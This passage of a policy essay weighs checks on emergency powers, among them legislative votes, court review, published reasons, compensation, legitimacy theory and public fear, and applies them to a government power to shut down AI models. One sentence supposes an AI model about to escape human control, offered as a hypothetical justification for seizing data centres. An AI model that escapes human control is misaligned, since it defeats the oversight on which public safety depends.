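The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions this way, because a measure with legal force has to go to the president for signature or veto. To end an emergency, Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto effectively insurmountable.

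Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution from Congress ending the Covid-19 emergency. Congress's power to end emergencies therefore works when it is least needed, because the president is already willing to give up the powers.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if more than half of the National Assembly demands it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the assembly. Parliamentary staff and crowds of citizens delayed the soldiers, and 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours and later lost his office. The rule let legislators end martial law by vote, but it would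 have been useless if the soldiers had tried harder to stop them from voting.

Requiring more approvals does not necessarily keep governments within the law. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, to be unlawful. Dictatorships broke the rules more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where the constitution required the additional approval of a second chamber. The simplest explanation is that a government in a hurry then has one more requirement it can ignore.

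### Courts, reasons and compensation

American courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, treating this as a political question. Nearly 100 statutory powers require only a declaration of emergency, so a judge may have no legal standard to apply. Judges have been more willing to ask whether a measure exceeds the statute behind it, and the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs and Biden's cancellation of student debt on that ground.

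Lower courts have recently examined the facts as well. According to Diamond, a Trump-appointed judge blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon because the president's reasons were "simply untethered to facts". Five courts stopped the administration from halting offshore wind farm construction, although it cited national security. The wind cases are the closest of these to an AI shutdown, because the government was ordering private companies to stop work over a danger it said only it could assess. An AI developer may not get the same hearing, because Congress exempted the export-control statute used in June 2026 from ordinary judicial review.

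Courts elsewhere had mixed success in limiting emergency powers during the pandemic. In March 2020 the prime minister of Lesotho declared an emergency and shut down parliament. The next month the country's High Court ruled the shutdown illegal, and parliament returned. A court in Malawi struck down a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times against arbitrary detentions. President Bukele ignored the rulings, and in May 2021 he orchestrated the judges' removal.

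Judicial review can also do harm. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. A judge could similarly block a needed order against a dangerous AI model, which is a reason to let an order take effect for a few days before the hearing.

Publishing the reasons for an emergency has helped mainly by exposing weak ones. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country was producing too little energy. Diamond points out that the administration was meanwhile trying to stop new wind power. People could spot this contradiction only because the declaration gave a reason. But exposing it did not end the emergency, and Trump extended it a year later without further explanation. Published reasons can limit emergency powers only if a judge or legislature has the power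 to act on them.

Compensation has the least evidence behind it. Germany took ten years to agree to pay its energy companies for the reactor closures. Taxpayers bore the cost rather than the officials who had made the decision, most of whom had left their posts by then. Compensation is fair to a developer whose model turns out to be harmless, but little evidence suggests that the prospect of paying it makes officials more careful.

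The evidence favours emergency orders that end within weeks unless the legislature votes to extend them, and a court that can examine the grounds for an order within days. Requiring a legislative vote avoids the main defect of the American system, in which a president with the support of a third of either house can keep an emergency going indefinitely. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each extension would strengthen this safeguard. The evidence comes from individual cases rather than a controlled comparison, and El Salvador shows that neither safeguard works if the government stops obeying judges. The AI Kill Switch Act currently has neither an expiry date nor a deadline for the court.

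### Whether safety can justify authoritarian power

Mittiga (2022) argues in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* that a government that ignores all these safeguards might still have a rightful claim to obedience if nothing else could keep people alive. Most political theorists hold that legitimacy depends on democracy or respect for basic rights. Mittiga calls this contingent legitimacy, and argues that a more basic kind, foundational legitimacy, depends on a government's ability to keep its people safe.

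Mittiga argues that a government can normally protect both safety and democratic rights, but that the two can conflict in an emergency, and safety may then have to come first. During the pandemic, for example, severe limits on movement and association became legitimate. Mittiga considers climate change an even graver threat to safety, so if democratic methods fail to contain it, legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian approach. Mittiga finds this conclusion unsettling, and says that people who don't want authoritarian power to become legitimate should act before a crisis arises that only such power can resolve.

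Mittiga's argument applies easily to AI. If a model were about to escape human control and only an unlawful seizure of data centres could stop it, many people would think the seizure justified. His argument makes a stronger claim than the magnitude argument, which concerns whether an order's benefits outweigh its harms, because it also implies that citizens may have a duty to obey the order.

The pandemic supports Mittiga's conclusion less than it first appears to. Edgell and colleagues treated limits on movement as compatible with democratic standards if they were temporary, proportionate and fairly enforced. Many democracies imposed such limits through their parliaments and later lifted them. These limits were severe, but they weren't authoritarian in the sense of escaping accountability. The practices that did escape accountability showed no benefit in lives saved. Mittiga needs a case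 where a government could protect people only by avoiding scrutiny, and such cases are rare. For AI, the most likely case would be an emergency lasting hours, such as when a government must stop an attack before a court could meet.

*Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) agrees with two earlier writers, Lazar and Wallace, that authoritarianism is not the answer to climate change. It adds that the type of regime is not the main obstacle, because industries that depend on fossil fuels can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. AI companies could capture policy in the same way. A president with unchecked power over AI might use that power to protect a favoured developer, and nobody outside the government could stop it.

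ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* reverses Mittiga's categories. It contends that Western states have failed to enact meaningful climate policies because they are not properly democratic, so the remedy would be more democracy. That is plausible for decisions that can take years, such as how much computing power companies may use for AI research, but it doesn't help an official who must decide by morning.

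The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, raises a deeper objection. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, describes freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master never mistreats him is still unfree, because the master could start at any time and nobody could stop him. By this standard, officials with an unchecked power to switch off AI systems dominate people even if they use it only against dangerous models. Developers learn to keep officials happy, and the newspapers and hospitals that depend on their products may do the same.

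Something similar happened after the June 2026 order, when companies reportedly concluded that they could no longer risk opposing the White House. Mittiga's argument does not resolve this problem, because a government can keep people safe while dominating them.

But the republican objection is to unchecked power, which companies can hold as well as governments. A company that decides alone whether to release a model that could help someone start an epidemic has unchecked power over the public, and abolishing emergency powers would leave that power in place. People who hold the republican view therefore have reason to support a shutdown power that the developer can challenge in court and the legislature can end. The record of past emergencies supports roughly the same arrangement.

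### What frightened people will accept

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) found that fear for their health made people more willing to sacrifice civil liberties during the pandemic. The estimate draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries, and uses both experiments and natural differences in people's exposure to the virus. When people's insecurity about their health rose by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and one more worried than five-sixths of the population, their willingness to sacrifice civil liberties rose by 68 to 83% of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese citizen.

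People's stated views matched what they did, such as whether they wanted tracing apps, gave donations or signed petitions. In every country, people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing to give up rights than more advantaged people. People who had lived under communist regimes were also more reluctant. Those who expect officials to use a power against them are understandably less willing to grant it.

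Polls about AI show wide support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are consistent with this, though those voters may have been thinking of noise or electricity bills.

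None of this measures support for an emergency order. A useful poll would ask whether a cabinet secretary should be able to switch off an AI product the respondent relies on, based on evidence the public cannot see, and how long the shutdown should be allowed to last. Support would probably be below 80% and might depend on the secretary's party. If people respond to AI as they did to the virus, support would also rise after a disaster.

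Acceptance is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy. An official who wants a new power can increase acceptance by frightening people, whether or not the danger is real. This doesn't increase legitimacy, because fear doesn't make an order more lawful or fair. An order against a developer that had received no reasons and no hearing would be unfair even if 90% of the public approved of it.

Conversely, a legitimate order can be unpopular. A judge might uphold a well-founded suspension of a chatbot that millions of people love, and those users might hate the decision. If they moved to copies hosted abroad, officials would find the order hard to enforce. Governments therefore need public acceptance, and the safest way to get it is to announce the rules before anyone is frightened and then follow them.

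### People outside the country that gives the order

An American shutdown order can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people who cannot vote in American elections. The June order, for example, cut off British companies, which had no member of Congress to complain to.

Foreigners also bear the risk when the American government decides not to act. Suppose officials lift an order after making a private deal with the developer, and the model then helps someone start an epidemic in Jakarta. The people who died would have had no say in the deal and probably would not have known about it. Any account of legitimacy that counts only the foreigners who lose access leaves out the larger group who bear this risk.

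Some democratic theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. A frontier model affects almost everyone, so this principle would require something close to a world vote, which nobody could organise before an emergency order. Over the longer term, states could agree by treaty on when any of them may stop a system, which would at least give each government a voice on behalf of its people.

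The law offers foreigners limited protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely by race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, as Edgell and colleagues note, but the list does not include nationality. The European Court of Human Rights faulted Britain for detaining only foreign terrorism suspects, but those men were in British prisons. A hospital in Manila that loses access to an American AI model would struggle to bring a similar claim.

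A government can do a lot for foreigners without giving them a vote. It can apply the same restrictions to citizens and foreigners unless nationality is relevant to the danger. It can warn allied governments before an order takes effect and share the evidence with them in confidence, so they can protect their own systems. It can exempt foreign hospitals and power companies by name, much as the Commerce Department eventually did for users of Mythos. And it can let foreign customers challenge an order in its courts on the same terms as American customers.

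These steps would also serve the government's own interests. If it cuts off foreign users without warning, they have a reason to switch to models it cannot shut off, including the Chinese models that anyone can download. The next emergency order would then protect fewer people at home and abroad.
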